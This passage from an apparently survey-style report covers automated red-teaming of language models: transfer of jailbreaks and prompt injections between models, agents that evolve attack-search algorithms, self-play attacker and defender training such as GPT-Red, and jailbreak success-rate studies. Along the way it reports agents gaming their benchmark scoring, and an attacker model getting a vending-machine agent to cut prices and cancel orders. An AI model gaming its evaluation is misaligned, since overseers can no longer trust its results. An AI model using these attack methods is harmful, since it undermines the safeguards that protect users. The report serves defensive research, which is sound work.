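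| Target | Success with WildChat | Success with UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B (training target) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the system message | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the user's message | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% |

The attacks worked almost as well on a Llama model nearly nine times the size of the training target, but they were far less effective against models from other companies, so size does not explain the drop. WildChat may include jailbreaks written by real users, and when it was left out of the investigator's data, the attacks on Claude stopped working altogether. Much of the success against closed models may therefore have come from techniques that people devised and the investigator learned from its data.

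All of these targets date from 2024, so the table shows how attacks transfer between developers rather than between model generations. Wallace and colleagues tested newer targets and found that GPT-Red's attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models.

A fixed attack is especially likely to fail on a new model because it can't change when the model refuses. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks on AI agents that could make payments, each against 14 models. Only 83 attacks got any model to make a payment it shouldn't have, 43 of those worked on just one model, and none worked on more than five. These figures exclude a test level at which the agent's own instructions told it to comply. The attacks didn't come from trained attackers, but a trained attacker's saved prompts would have the same problem.

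An attacker that can respond to the new target does better. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a 14-billion-parameter multi-turn attacker had success rates of 82% to 93% across three targets, although it had trained against only GPT-4.1. So the skill of producing successful prompts lasts longer than a collection of them, which can lose its value quickly. An attacker may also be able to retrain against a new model, if the provider doesn't notice and block the many queries this takes.

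### Agents that improve the attack algorithm

The agents in *Claudini* write algorithms that, like GCG, search for attack strings. Each agent begins with a library of 33 published algorithms, a record of how well they perform, and a script that tests any new algorithm within a fixed amount of computation. It proposes an algorithm, writes the code, runs the test and uses the result to plan the next version. Every version joins the library, and the loop can run for a hundred rounds without human involvement.

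An algorithm's score depends on how likely its string *x* makes the target to write a chosen text. If the text consists of the tokens *t*₁ to *t_n*, the loss is

*L*(*x*) = −Σ log *p*(*t_i* | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*_(*i*−1)),

added up over all *n* tokens, and a lower loss is better. This is the reward that Li and colleagues used with its sign reversed. In *Claudini*, though, the researchers use it to compare algorithms, while each algorithm uses it to look for a string.

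For practice, the agents had to make three open models of about 7 billion parameters write sequences of ten random tokens. The sequences had no meaning to exploit, so an algorithm could score well only by searching well. The researchers then tried the best algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. The agents had never practised on this model or on prompt injection.

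The test used 50 ordinary instructions. Each came with untrusted text containing the attack, which had to make the model write one particular word instead of following the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6's best algorithm succeeded on all 50. The best of 25 earlier methods succeeded on 41 (82%), even after an automatic tuning tool had run 100 trials on each to find good settings. The same kind of agent also found attacks that worked more often than earlier methods against an open safety classifier.

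After tuning, the best published attack failed on nine of the 50 instructions, while the agent's algorithm failed on none. Testing a defence only against published attacks can therefore understate its weakness. However, forcing one harmless word is a modest goal, and the result concerns prompt injection rather than refusal training.

The researchers compared four agents on the random-token task, using fresh sequences for the final test. They excluded a shortcut that GPT-5.5 had found.

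| Source of the algorithm | Loss in practice | Loss in final test | Success on Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 92% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 | not reported |
| Best earlier method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 | 82% |
| Best earlier method, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 | not reported |

The difference between Opus and Kimi is too small to mean much, given how widely the losses varied between sequences. But Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, so anyone can run an agent of this quality without Anthropic's or OpenAI's permission. GLM-5.1 did worse than automatic tuning, so using a capable model doesn't guarantee better results. The models also ran in different agent software, which may explain part of the ranking.

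GPT-5.5's shortcut shows that the score can be misleading. Within eight attempts, it found that the rules allowed it to place the target sequence in the input from the start. This gave the lowest loss in the final test, 0.04, but the resulting algorithm did worse than the tuned earlier methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B. Claude also began to game the scoring in another run, after running out of legitimate ideas.

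The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. When the researchers replaced the library with GCG alone, Opus's lowest practice loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12 and GPT-5.5's from 1.06 to 6.03, even though both still had internet access. This left Opus behind the best tuned method from the literature. Even with the full library, most of the improvement came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get a stalled search moving again.

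That dependence is only mildly reassuring, because the library is made up of published research that anyone can collect. An agent may make the fastest progress on well-studied types of attack.

*Claudini*'s results do not carry over directly to closed models. The algorithms need the target's gradients to find each string. The agents developed them on other models but still had to use Meta-SecAlign's own gradients to attack it, and customers of Anthropic or OpenAI have no such access. An attacker could find strings on an open model and try them on a closed one, but the investigators' success rate fell from 100% on Llama to 26% or less on Claude, which suggests that these strings could also become much less effective. The results apply much more directly to companies that deploy open-weight models, since an attacker can download the same weights.

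### Attacks on closed models and deployed agents

In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) of Microsoft used the same kind of loop with black-box access. Claude Code rewrote a program that generates jailbreaks, using only the targets' replies and the verdicts of three judges. The system produced two collections of 200 prompts. On models not used in the search, one collection raised the average attack success rate by 17.0 percentage points over the strongest earlier collection. The other, which the agent developed against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, gained up to 16 points on frontier targets that older prompts rarely broke. Producing both took about 15 hours and cost $116.

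These gains are over published prompts, which developers have had time to study and train against. A new collection has an advantage simply because it is new, and AutoRISE's prompts may lose that advantage once developers have done the same with them.

A further experiment avoids this problem by comparing three versions of AutoRISE attacking GPT-4.1. When the agent could change only numerical settings, an average of 46% of attempts succeeded in the last 13 of 30 rounds. This rose to 64% when it could also add written attack techniques, and to 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. The agent used the same model each time, so the improvement came from giving it more to change, and the attacker's general capability would not predict that improvement either.

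Most of these targets only answered questions. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) attacked Claude Code and Codex, two products that edit files and run commands, so a successful attack could cause real damage. Both products ran open-weight models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, so the results don't measure how well Claude or GPT models resist these attacks. The attacking system records why each attack worked and uses these explanations to write attacks for new tasks.

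With one attempt at each new task, the new system succeeded 47.0% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks, compared with 32.8% for the strongest rival method, an adapted AutoRISE. A stronger attacking model may explain some of the lead, because Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 conducted the research for the new system, while Qwen-3.7-Max wrote the rivals' attacks during the search.

The result is less dramatic when compared with a simpler baseline. Replaying the attacks that came with the benchmarks, without any search, succeeded on about 37% of tasks when averaged in the same way, better than any of the rival methods. On DTap, one of the three benchmarks, the replayed attacks did slightly better than the new system, with 48.6% against 47.6% for Claude Code and 37.1% against 36.7% for Codex. The new system's advantage came from the other two benchmarks.

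Success during the search was also a poor guide to success on new tasks. When Mao and colleagues removed the component that reviewed the system's explanations, success during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on new tasks dropped by 17.8 points. The explanations also helped with defence. Fixing the conditions they identified cut attack success on one benchmark by 41 points, about 14 points more than the best general-purpose defence did.

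## Training attackers and defenders against each other

Developers can strengthen a model against attacks through adversarial training, in which they attack the model during training and adjust its weights so that it handles those attacks correctly. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers, which could be fooled by tiny changes to a picture. For language models, the attacks come from human red-teamers, other models prompted to write them, or real incidents, and reinforcement learning rewards the model being trained for resisting them.

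A model soon learns to resist a fixed collection of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues used self-play, in which the attacker trains too. Once the defender resists one kind of attack, the attacker stops earning rewards for it and has to find another, which the defender then trains on.

OpenAI built GPT-Red through self-play, and it provides the best evidence of what the method can do for a leading model. But that evidence mostly concerns prompt injection. The published experiments on self-play for refusal training used much smaller models.

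### One round of self-play

Suppose the defender is an assistant that reads a user's email. In OpenAI's procedure, a round of training goes like this:

1. The training system chooses a scenario, a defender and a place where the attacker can write, such as the body of one email. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as making the assistant send a secret key to an outside address.
2. The attacker searches for an attack. It can test drafts on the defender, read the results and revise them before submitting a final version.
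3. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An attack that breaks the rules of the scenario earns nothing.
4. The defender continues with the user's task and reads the email that contains the attack.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the assistant does what the attack was meant to make it do. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models, and another round begins.

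The validity check keeps the attacker from earning rewards for attacks that no outsider could carry out. A criminal may be able to plant a message in someone's inbox, for example, but usually can't rewrite the email program or the user's own instructions. Some of OpenAI's attackers still exploited loopholes, such as by writing ambiguous requests that led the automatic grader to mark a reasonable answer as a violation.

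The defender's reward depends partly on the user's task because a defender that did nothing would resist every attack.

Training the attacker takes much more compute than prompting an existing model to attack. To test whether this training helps, Wallace and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on direct prompt injections, with a small GPT-5 model as the defender. They trained the defender separately against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could also query the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. On attacks not used in training, the defender trained through self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

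During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist the current strategy and recovered when the attacker found a new one. The attacker tried plainly overriding the defender's instructions early on, and only later began imitating the defender's private reasoning, an attack that Wallace and colleagues call "fake chain-of-thought".

### Why several defenders help

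Reinforcement learning tends to make attackers repetitive, because reusing an attack that works is easier than finding another. Perez and colleagues saw this in 2022, and so did Wallace and colleagues in self-play with a single defender, where the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training a defender against only those strategies does not reward robustness to others.

When an attacker trains against several defenders, it earns more reward by testing each one to find its particular weakness. If one defender resists fake reasoning and another resists false claims of authority, for example, no single trick will beat them both.

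In an early run, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tested the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed there, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to each defender. Varied attacks are useful for training.

An attacker might also forget earlier attacks as it learns new ones, and so beat only the defender it currently faces. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by testing attackers saved at different stages of self-play against defenders saved at other stages. Later attackers were better at breaking almost every defender, including those from later in training, while the earliest attackers did poorly. By contrast, attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender.

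These results come from one type of task, but they matter for any claim that self-play has made a model robust, because a defender that resists the attacker it trained with may still fail against an attacker that has trained for longer.

### GPT-Red as an attacker

OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of recent GPT-5 models. The defenders included OpenAI's most robust earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The training also included some ordinary tasks to keep GPT-Red good at following instructions and using tools.

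The main test used scenarios from a public competition, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which people tried to plant instructions in the material that AI agents read. The researchers came from the security company Gray Swan AI, several AI developers, and the British and American government institutes that test AI. OpenAI built an internal copy of the competition, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

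Wallace and colleagues report on OpenAI's website that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. This doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people at red teaming in general. Wallace and colleagues note that people may think of new scenarios or kinds of attack, whereas this test supplied the scenarios in advance.

GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when it had to write one attack without testing it, and much better when it could query GPT-5.1 and revise its drafts. Part of GPT-Red's advantage over people therefore comes from being able to test and revise its attacks, which a model can do without being trained as an attacker.

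GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than GPT-5.5 even when both could query the target. GPT-Red tended to make more queries, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because it also had a higher attack success rate after the same number of queries. Since GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, the two models probably have similar general capability, and a formula based on the capability gap would predict similar results for both. The difference is mostly in what this report calls attack skill.

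Some of the difference may instead come from GPT-5.5 being less willing to write attacks. It is a production model with its refusal training in place, and Wallace and colleagues don't report how often it declined to write one. Comparing GPT-Red with a copy of GPT-5.5 that doesn't refuse would separate the two explanations.

A second experiment suggests that skill matters most after the easy attacks have run out. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. Each attacker could work through the scenarios in any order and apply what it learned in one to the next. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. The experiment had only three runs per attacker, but willingness alone can't easily explain the difference, because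 GPT-5.5 had clearly been willing to attack.

GPT-Red also attacked a deployed system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed attacks in a simulation and then used them against the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. A single case is little evidence about success rates, but it shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on the live system. The operator would then have little chance to notice the failed attempts, because they would happen in the simulation.

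### The hardening of GPT-5.6

OpenAI first trained GPT-Red through self-play against earlier models, not GPT-5.6. OpenAI then used GPT-Red, without training it further, to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training.

OpenAI measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked against a defender, then used the weaker half to train GPT-5.6 and kept the stronger half for evaluation. It also reserved whole datasets for evaluation, along with one domain, agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands.

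The results use different measures, so they can't be averaged or ranked:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.05% |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red in the copied competition | Average share of attempts that succeeded | Below 4% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domain | Average share of attacks resisted | More than 50%, up to 89% |
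| Human attacks from the competition | Share of attacks resisted | 100% |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Share of attacks resisted | 95.9% |

GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the fake chain-of-thought attacks, so the improvement on those attacks is very large. Wallace and colleagues also report that, on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

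The defender did worse on held-out attacks, which it had never seen, but these results are probably more informative because a real attacker will also look for something new to the defender. On the set where it did worst, the attacks may still have succeeded nearly half the time. OpenAI had chosen many of the held-out attacks for their strength, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, and some of the failures reflect ambiguous cases or grading errors.

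The 84% against GPT-5.1 and the figure below 4% for GPT-5.6 come from the same competition scenarios, but they aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of scenarios and the second is a share of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the second measure as the number of successful attacks divided by all queries to the defender. An attacker that broke every scenario once, using 25 queries each time, would score 4%. Wallace and colleagues don't report the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red eventually broke GPT-5.6, which would be comparable with the 84%.

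GPT-Red's per-attempt success rate in the competition scenarios fell with each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, and these results are directly comparable. The tests ran without the extra safeguards around OpenAI's products, so a real attacker should succeed less often than these figures suggest.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because Wallace and colleagues don't report a version of GPT-5.6 trained without its attacks. OpenAI had also used weaker forerunners of GPT-Red on several earlier models, and each new model differed in other ways. On a set of known attacks hidden in connected services such as email, GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% and GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1%, which means much of that progress came before GPT-Red itself existed. The smaller experiment with fixed and trained attackers is better evidence that self-play contributed.

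Wallace and colleagues state that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and that tests for over-refusal found no problem, but they don't give the scores. The system card provides some support, since the share of harmless biology questions that the model answered rose from 91.7% for GPT-5.5 to 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, those questions don't test whether an agent has become too suspicious of legitimate instructions, such as a colleague's request in an email that the user asked it to act on.

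### Refusal training in GPT-5.6

GPT-Red's training included jailbreak scenarios, in which the attacker tries to steer a conversation towards a harmful request. A judge scores the defender's answer by how close it comes to the most harmful answer possible. OpenAI rejected attacks that already contained the harmful material and only asked the defender to translate it, because the answer would give the attacker nothing new.

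The paper gives no separate results for GPT-Red's use of these jailbreaks or for GPT-5.6's resistance to them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, and the attacks they describe adding to GPT-5.6's training were prompt injections. The paper therefore provides no evidence that the work improved refusal training.

The system card suggests that refusals improved little or not at all. In one test, attackers used strategies from OpenAI's own red teaming and adapted them during a conversation. The test measured the worst-case defender success rate, which becomes more demanding as the attacker's budget grows. GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that the test is still changing and treats the results as a rough guide. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers revised versions of the models released that August,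 also found jailbreak resistance comparable to that of recent predecessors.

Refusals in biology became slightly worse. On prompts about severe misuse, the share of answers graded safe fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On prompts about research with both peaceful and harmful uses, it fell from 92.6% to 91.1%. Since the model also refused fewer harmless questions, OpenAI may have shifted the balance between caution and helpfulness. The prompts were fixed, so these results don't show how the model would do against an adaptive attacker.

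Within a single generation, resistance to OpenAI's prompt injections rose sharply while resistance to jailbreaks hardly changed. If a model has learned to ignore instructions from the wrong source, that is therefore weak evidence that the same training made it better at refusing harmful requests from its user.

OpenAI used automated attackers against the finished product's defences against harmful requests. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computation on A100 graphics processors to search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests without adjustment. It then measured how many tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, an attacker could complete with the best jailbreak. With the product's blocking system switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0%, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without the jailbreak. With blocking on, it completed 10.0%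 at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

The 0% applies only to that one jailbreak, and it reflects the safeguards around the model as well as the model's training. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. Its testers had help that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have, including the wording of OpenAI's policies and live readings from its classifiers. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

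### A new attacker against the finished model

GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 during the tests and revise its attacks after refusals, so GPT-5.6 faced an adaptive attacker. But GPT-Red's weights no longer changed, so it couldn't learn over thousands of scenarios which new strategies work on GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 had already trained on attacks that GPT-Red wrote.

A stricter test would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 and measure its success. Wallace and colleagues don't report such a test. Their comparison of attackers and defenders from different stages of training suggests that a new attacker would find more weaknesses, because attackers with more training were better at breaking nearly every defender. They also expect more robust models to help them train stronger attackers, and they say robustness is far from solved.

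TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that independent tests are still needed because the published figures came from OpenAI's own scenarios. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has run one, which measured how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given number of attempts on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results.

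| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

Anthropic found almost no difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI reported steady gains from one model to the next. The companies' results for the smaller models also conflict. On OpenAI's set of known attacks on web search and function calls, Terra resisted 94.6% and Sol 91.0%, but Terra was clearly weaker than Sol in Anthropic's test.

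One possible explanation is that training on GPT-Red's attacks protects a model best against similar attacks. GPT-5.5 may also have gained much of the available protection from GPT-Red's predecessors. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a test that its own model won, and differences in settings could explain part of the gap between the companies' findings. Even so, the test gives reason to doubt that the gains OpenAI measured will hold against other attackers.

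The tests agree more closely on single attempts. Anthropic's attacks on Sol worked 3.1% of the time on the first attempt. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a success rate of about 3.8% for GPT-Red's stronger injections. If fifteen attempts were independent and each had a 3.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time. The observed rate of 20% suggests that successful attacks cluster in certain scenarios, so an attacker who found one of these could succeed much more often than average.

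OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming, and less likely to refuse harmless requests. This comparison covers refusals, but it uses human attacks rather than attacks from a model trained to attack.

### Self-play for refusal training

Researchers have tested more directly, on smaller models, whether self-play can improve refusals. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The model first rewrites a request to get it past the defender, then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning.

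Liu and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If *a* is the attacker's prompt and *d* is the defender's reply, a reward model gives the pair a score *r*(*a*, *d*) between −1 and 1. The attacker tries to lower the average score and the defender to raise it:

min over attackers, max over defenders, of E[*r*(*a*, *d*)],

where E means the average over the prompts and replies that the two produce. A harmful reply scores below zero, a plain refusal scores zero, and a safe and useful reply scores above zero.

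From this they derive a guarantee that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to any prompt will be safe. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender could always get zero by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. If any prompt still drew an unsafe reply, which would score below zero, the attacker could do better by using that prompt every time, and the game would not be in equilibrium.

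The guarantee counts a reply as safe if the reward model scores it as safe, and the reward model can be wrong. It also assumes that the attacker can choose any prompt, whereas a real attacker tries only a small fraction of them. If the attacker keeps using a few kinds of attack, training can appear to have stabilised when the defender has never faced most of the attacks that would work. Liu and colleagues accept that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach, and they use the theorem mainly as a reason to train both sides.

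In the practical version, the attacker sometimes starts from a harmless request, makes it look suspicious, and wins if the defender refuses. This stops the defender from learning to refuse everything. A separate reward encourages the attacker to rewrite requests without changing whether they are harmful.

The researchers tested the method on five Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In models that already had safety training, the method cut attack success rates by up to 95% across 14 benchmarks. The attacks were also 17.8% more diverse, judged by similarity of meaning, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. That attacker converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when it started from unrelated requests.

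Microsoft's AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, uses separate models as attacker and defender. It updates the attacker for ten steps while the defender stays fixed, then does the reverse. A judge model rewards the defender for giving safe replies to attacks and useful replies to harmless requests. The attacker trains alone first because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. If both models start untrained, the defender soon wins almost every time and has little to learn from.

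The Microsoft researchers compared several methods with Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. AdvGame, an earlier method, also trains two models but learns from comparisons between better and worse outputs. The first four columns show the share of prompts that drew harmful content from the defender. The last column shows how often the defender answered prompts from the XSTest collection that sound dangerous but are harmless.

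| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

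Self-RedTeam halved the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks but barely changed the other three results, whereas in its best case the reduction was 95%. AdvGame produced the safest defender, but that defender refused nearly one in five harmless prompts. AdvGRPO's defender was somewhat less safe but refused fewer harmless prompts. The figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame come from the earlier AdvGame paper, so small differences between methods may not be meaningful.

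The larger AdvGRPO attacker, with 14 billion parameters, produced a safer defender than the smaller one on all four benchmarks, which suggests that a developer with a stronger attacker can train a stronger defender. Some of the gain may come from extra caution, because the defender trained against the larger attacker answered 88.8% of another set of harmless requests, compared with 95.6% for the one trained against the smaller attacker. The comparison also covers only two attacker sizes.

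Skipping the attacker's initial training also seemed to weaken the defender. Averaged over three runs, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. The runs without initial training varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

AdvGRPO's attackers kept using a narrow set of framings even as the defender changed. The researchers tried two remedies that encourage more varied wording. One increased diversity slightly but was hard to adjust. The other kept the wording varied but left the main strategy unchanged, because an attacker can express the same trick in many ways. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies directly, training against a wider range of defenders, or adding jailbreaks from other sources.

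Wallace and colleagues had already found that using several defenders made attacks more varied, though in prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. The lack of variety in AdvGRPO's attacks may explain why its defender was weak on DAN, a collection of human-written jailbreaks. Even after training against the larger attacker, the defender produced harmful content for 24.0% of those prompts. The benchmark's prompts were fixed, so an attacker that could adapt to the finished defender might succeed more often.

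## Whether newer models are harder for automated attackers to break

A new model can resist last year's attackers better than its predecessor did, yet fail more often against this year's attackers. This grid illustrates this with invented attack success rates.

| Attacker | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 10% | 4% |
| New attacker | 30% | 12% |

The old attacker's success rate falls from 10% against the old target to 4% against the new one, and the new attacker's falls from 30% to 12%. Both are 60% reductions, but if the attacker and target are updated together, the success rate rises from 10% to 12%. A test that keeps the attacker fixed therefore makes defence look much better than a test that updates both.

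Outside the laboratory, attackers and targets both change, so people who use the new target face the new attacker rather than the old one. The new target cuts the attack success rate by 60%, but the new attacker is three times as successful against either target. Users' risk has therefore risen slightly, from 10% to 12% (3 × 0.4 = 1.2).

A study that measured only the 10% and the 12% couldn't explain the rise, because the same two numbers could occur if attackers had not improved and the new target were slightly weaker than the old one. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring at least one of the other two cells, and published comparisons seldom fill the whole grid.

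### Three Claude models and two attackers

Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked three Claude models with the same 7,826 harmful requests in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Franco tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 first, and the newer Fable 5.1 some months later.

All three models faced TAP (the tree-search attack) and PAP, which in this study meant a single persuasive rewrite of each request, with no feedback. Unlocked open-weight models wrote the attacks. Franco counts each run of an attack on a request as one attempt, however many messages it takes, for a total of 15,652 attempts per target.

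Five judge models from different companies reviewed every apparent success, and a jailbreak counted only if at least four of them found the reply harmful. This rule is strict, since Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20.0% of the replies and each of the other four confirmed between 58% and 67%.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks, success per attempt | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
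| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion (PAP) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The same attacker succeeded less than half as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. Attacks on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, succeeded three times as often as attacks on Fable 5. Most of that increase came from persuasion. The judges confirmed 33 persuasive jailbreaks of Fable 5 and 597 of Fable 5.1, while successes with tree search rose from 393 to 685.

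Fable 5 gave empty replies, which can't be harmful, to 44% of the attempts. When Franco counted only answered attempts, Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search almost disappeared. The advantage remained under persuasion, so under that attack the two models differ in how they answer as well as how often.

The difference between the two Fable models under tree search also shrinks when unanswered attempts are excluded, but it doesn't disappear. Franco puts the remaining difference at exactly zero when discussing the study's limitations, but the results table gives 9.74% and 12.07%, which fit the study's counts and response rates.

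How to count empty replies depends on the purpose. Someone deciding which model to deploy should count them as protection, since an attacker gets nothing from them. For judging whether safety training has improved, it is better to exclude them, because a model can return them more often without getting better at recognising disguised requests. But excluding them could bias the adjusted rates, since each model left different requests unanswered and those requests may have been unusually easy or hard to exploit.

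### The missing half of the grid

Franco used Qwen3-32B as the attacker in the first round and the newer Qwen3.8-27B against Fable 5.1, because the first was no longer the strongest available. For the two Fable models, the grid therefore has two empty cells:

| Attacker | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.72% | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | not tested | 8.19% |

Both the target and the attacker changed between the 2.72% and 8.19% results, so the rise can't be attributed to either one alone. Franco acknowledges this and regards the direction of the difference as more reliable than its size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would separate the two effects, but nobody has done it.

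Franco gives three reasons to think that the difference in attackers doesn't fully explain the results. The two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family. A better attacker should have raised the success rate by about the same factor with both methods, but the factors differed. Fable 5.1 was also safer in one area. Tree search on child-safety requests succeeded 10.2% of the time against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Fable 5.1, a drop that a stronger attacker could hardly have caused.

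The argument from equal factors is the weakest of these. One-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes its only message, whereas tree search gives a mediocre attacker several chances. Greater attacker skill might well improve the one-shot method most.

The formula of Panfilov and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much the attacker could have contributed. With their slope of 1.73, the rise under tree search would require the attacker's general capability to increase by about 0.34 logits, such as from 75% to 81% on MMLU-Pro, which is quite possible between two generations of Qwen. The rise under persuasion would require 1.7 logits, equivalent to going from 50% to 85%, which is a lot to expect from a slightly smaller model of the same family. These estimates are loose because the formula comes from other methods with more attempts. They suggest that the newer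 attacker could account for all of the change under tree search but probably not all of the change under persuasion.

Some independent evidence suggests that the weakening is real. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the report released with the model, describes tests on Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights and fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. No attacker model wrote those single requests, but the result is in the same direction as Franco's for one-shot persuasion.

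The tree search on Fable 5.1 also differed in that the attacker scored its own attempts, whereas Qwen3.7 Max had scored them in the first round. The scorer steers the search and decides which replies the five judges see, so a stricter scorer leaves some successes uncounted. The judges confirmed 93.8% of the replies flagged in the Fable 5.1 search and only 59.9% of those flagged in the Fable 5 search. The new scorer may have been more accurate, but it may also have passed over borderline replies that the judges would have confirmed, in which case the 8.75% for Fable 5.1 is too low.

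The ranking of Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 depends on how many judges' votes are required. If Franco had required only one or two, Opus 4.8 would have been the weakest of the three models. Fable 5 was the most robust under every rule.

### Different weaknesses in each model

The three models also failed on different kinds of requests, which an overall success rate doesn't show. Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests, with attacks succeeding 26.7% of the time on phishing and ransomware and 21.9% on developing exploits. Neither of the two attacks got either Fable model to help with an exploit. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, followed by white-collar crime, at 31.7%. Fable 5 was the safest overall but the worst of the three on misinformation, where attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time.

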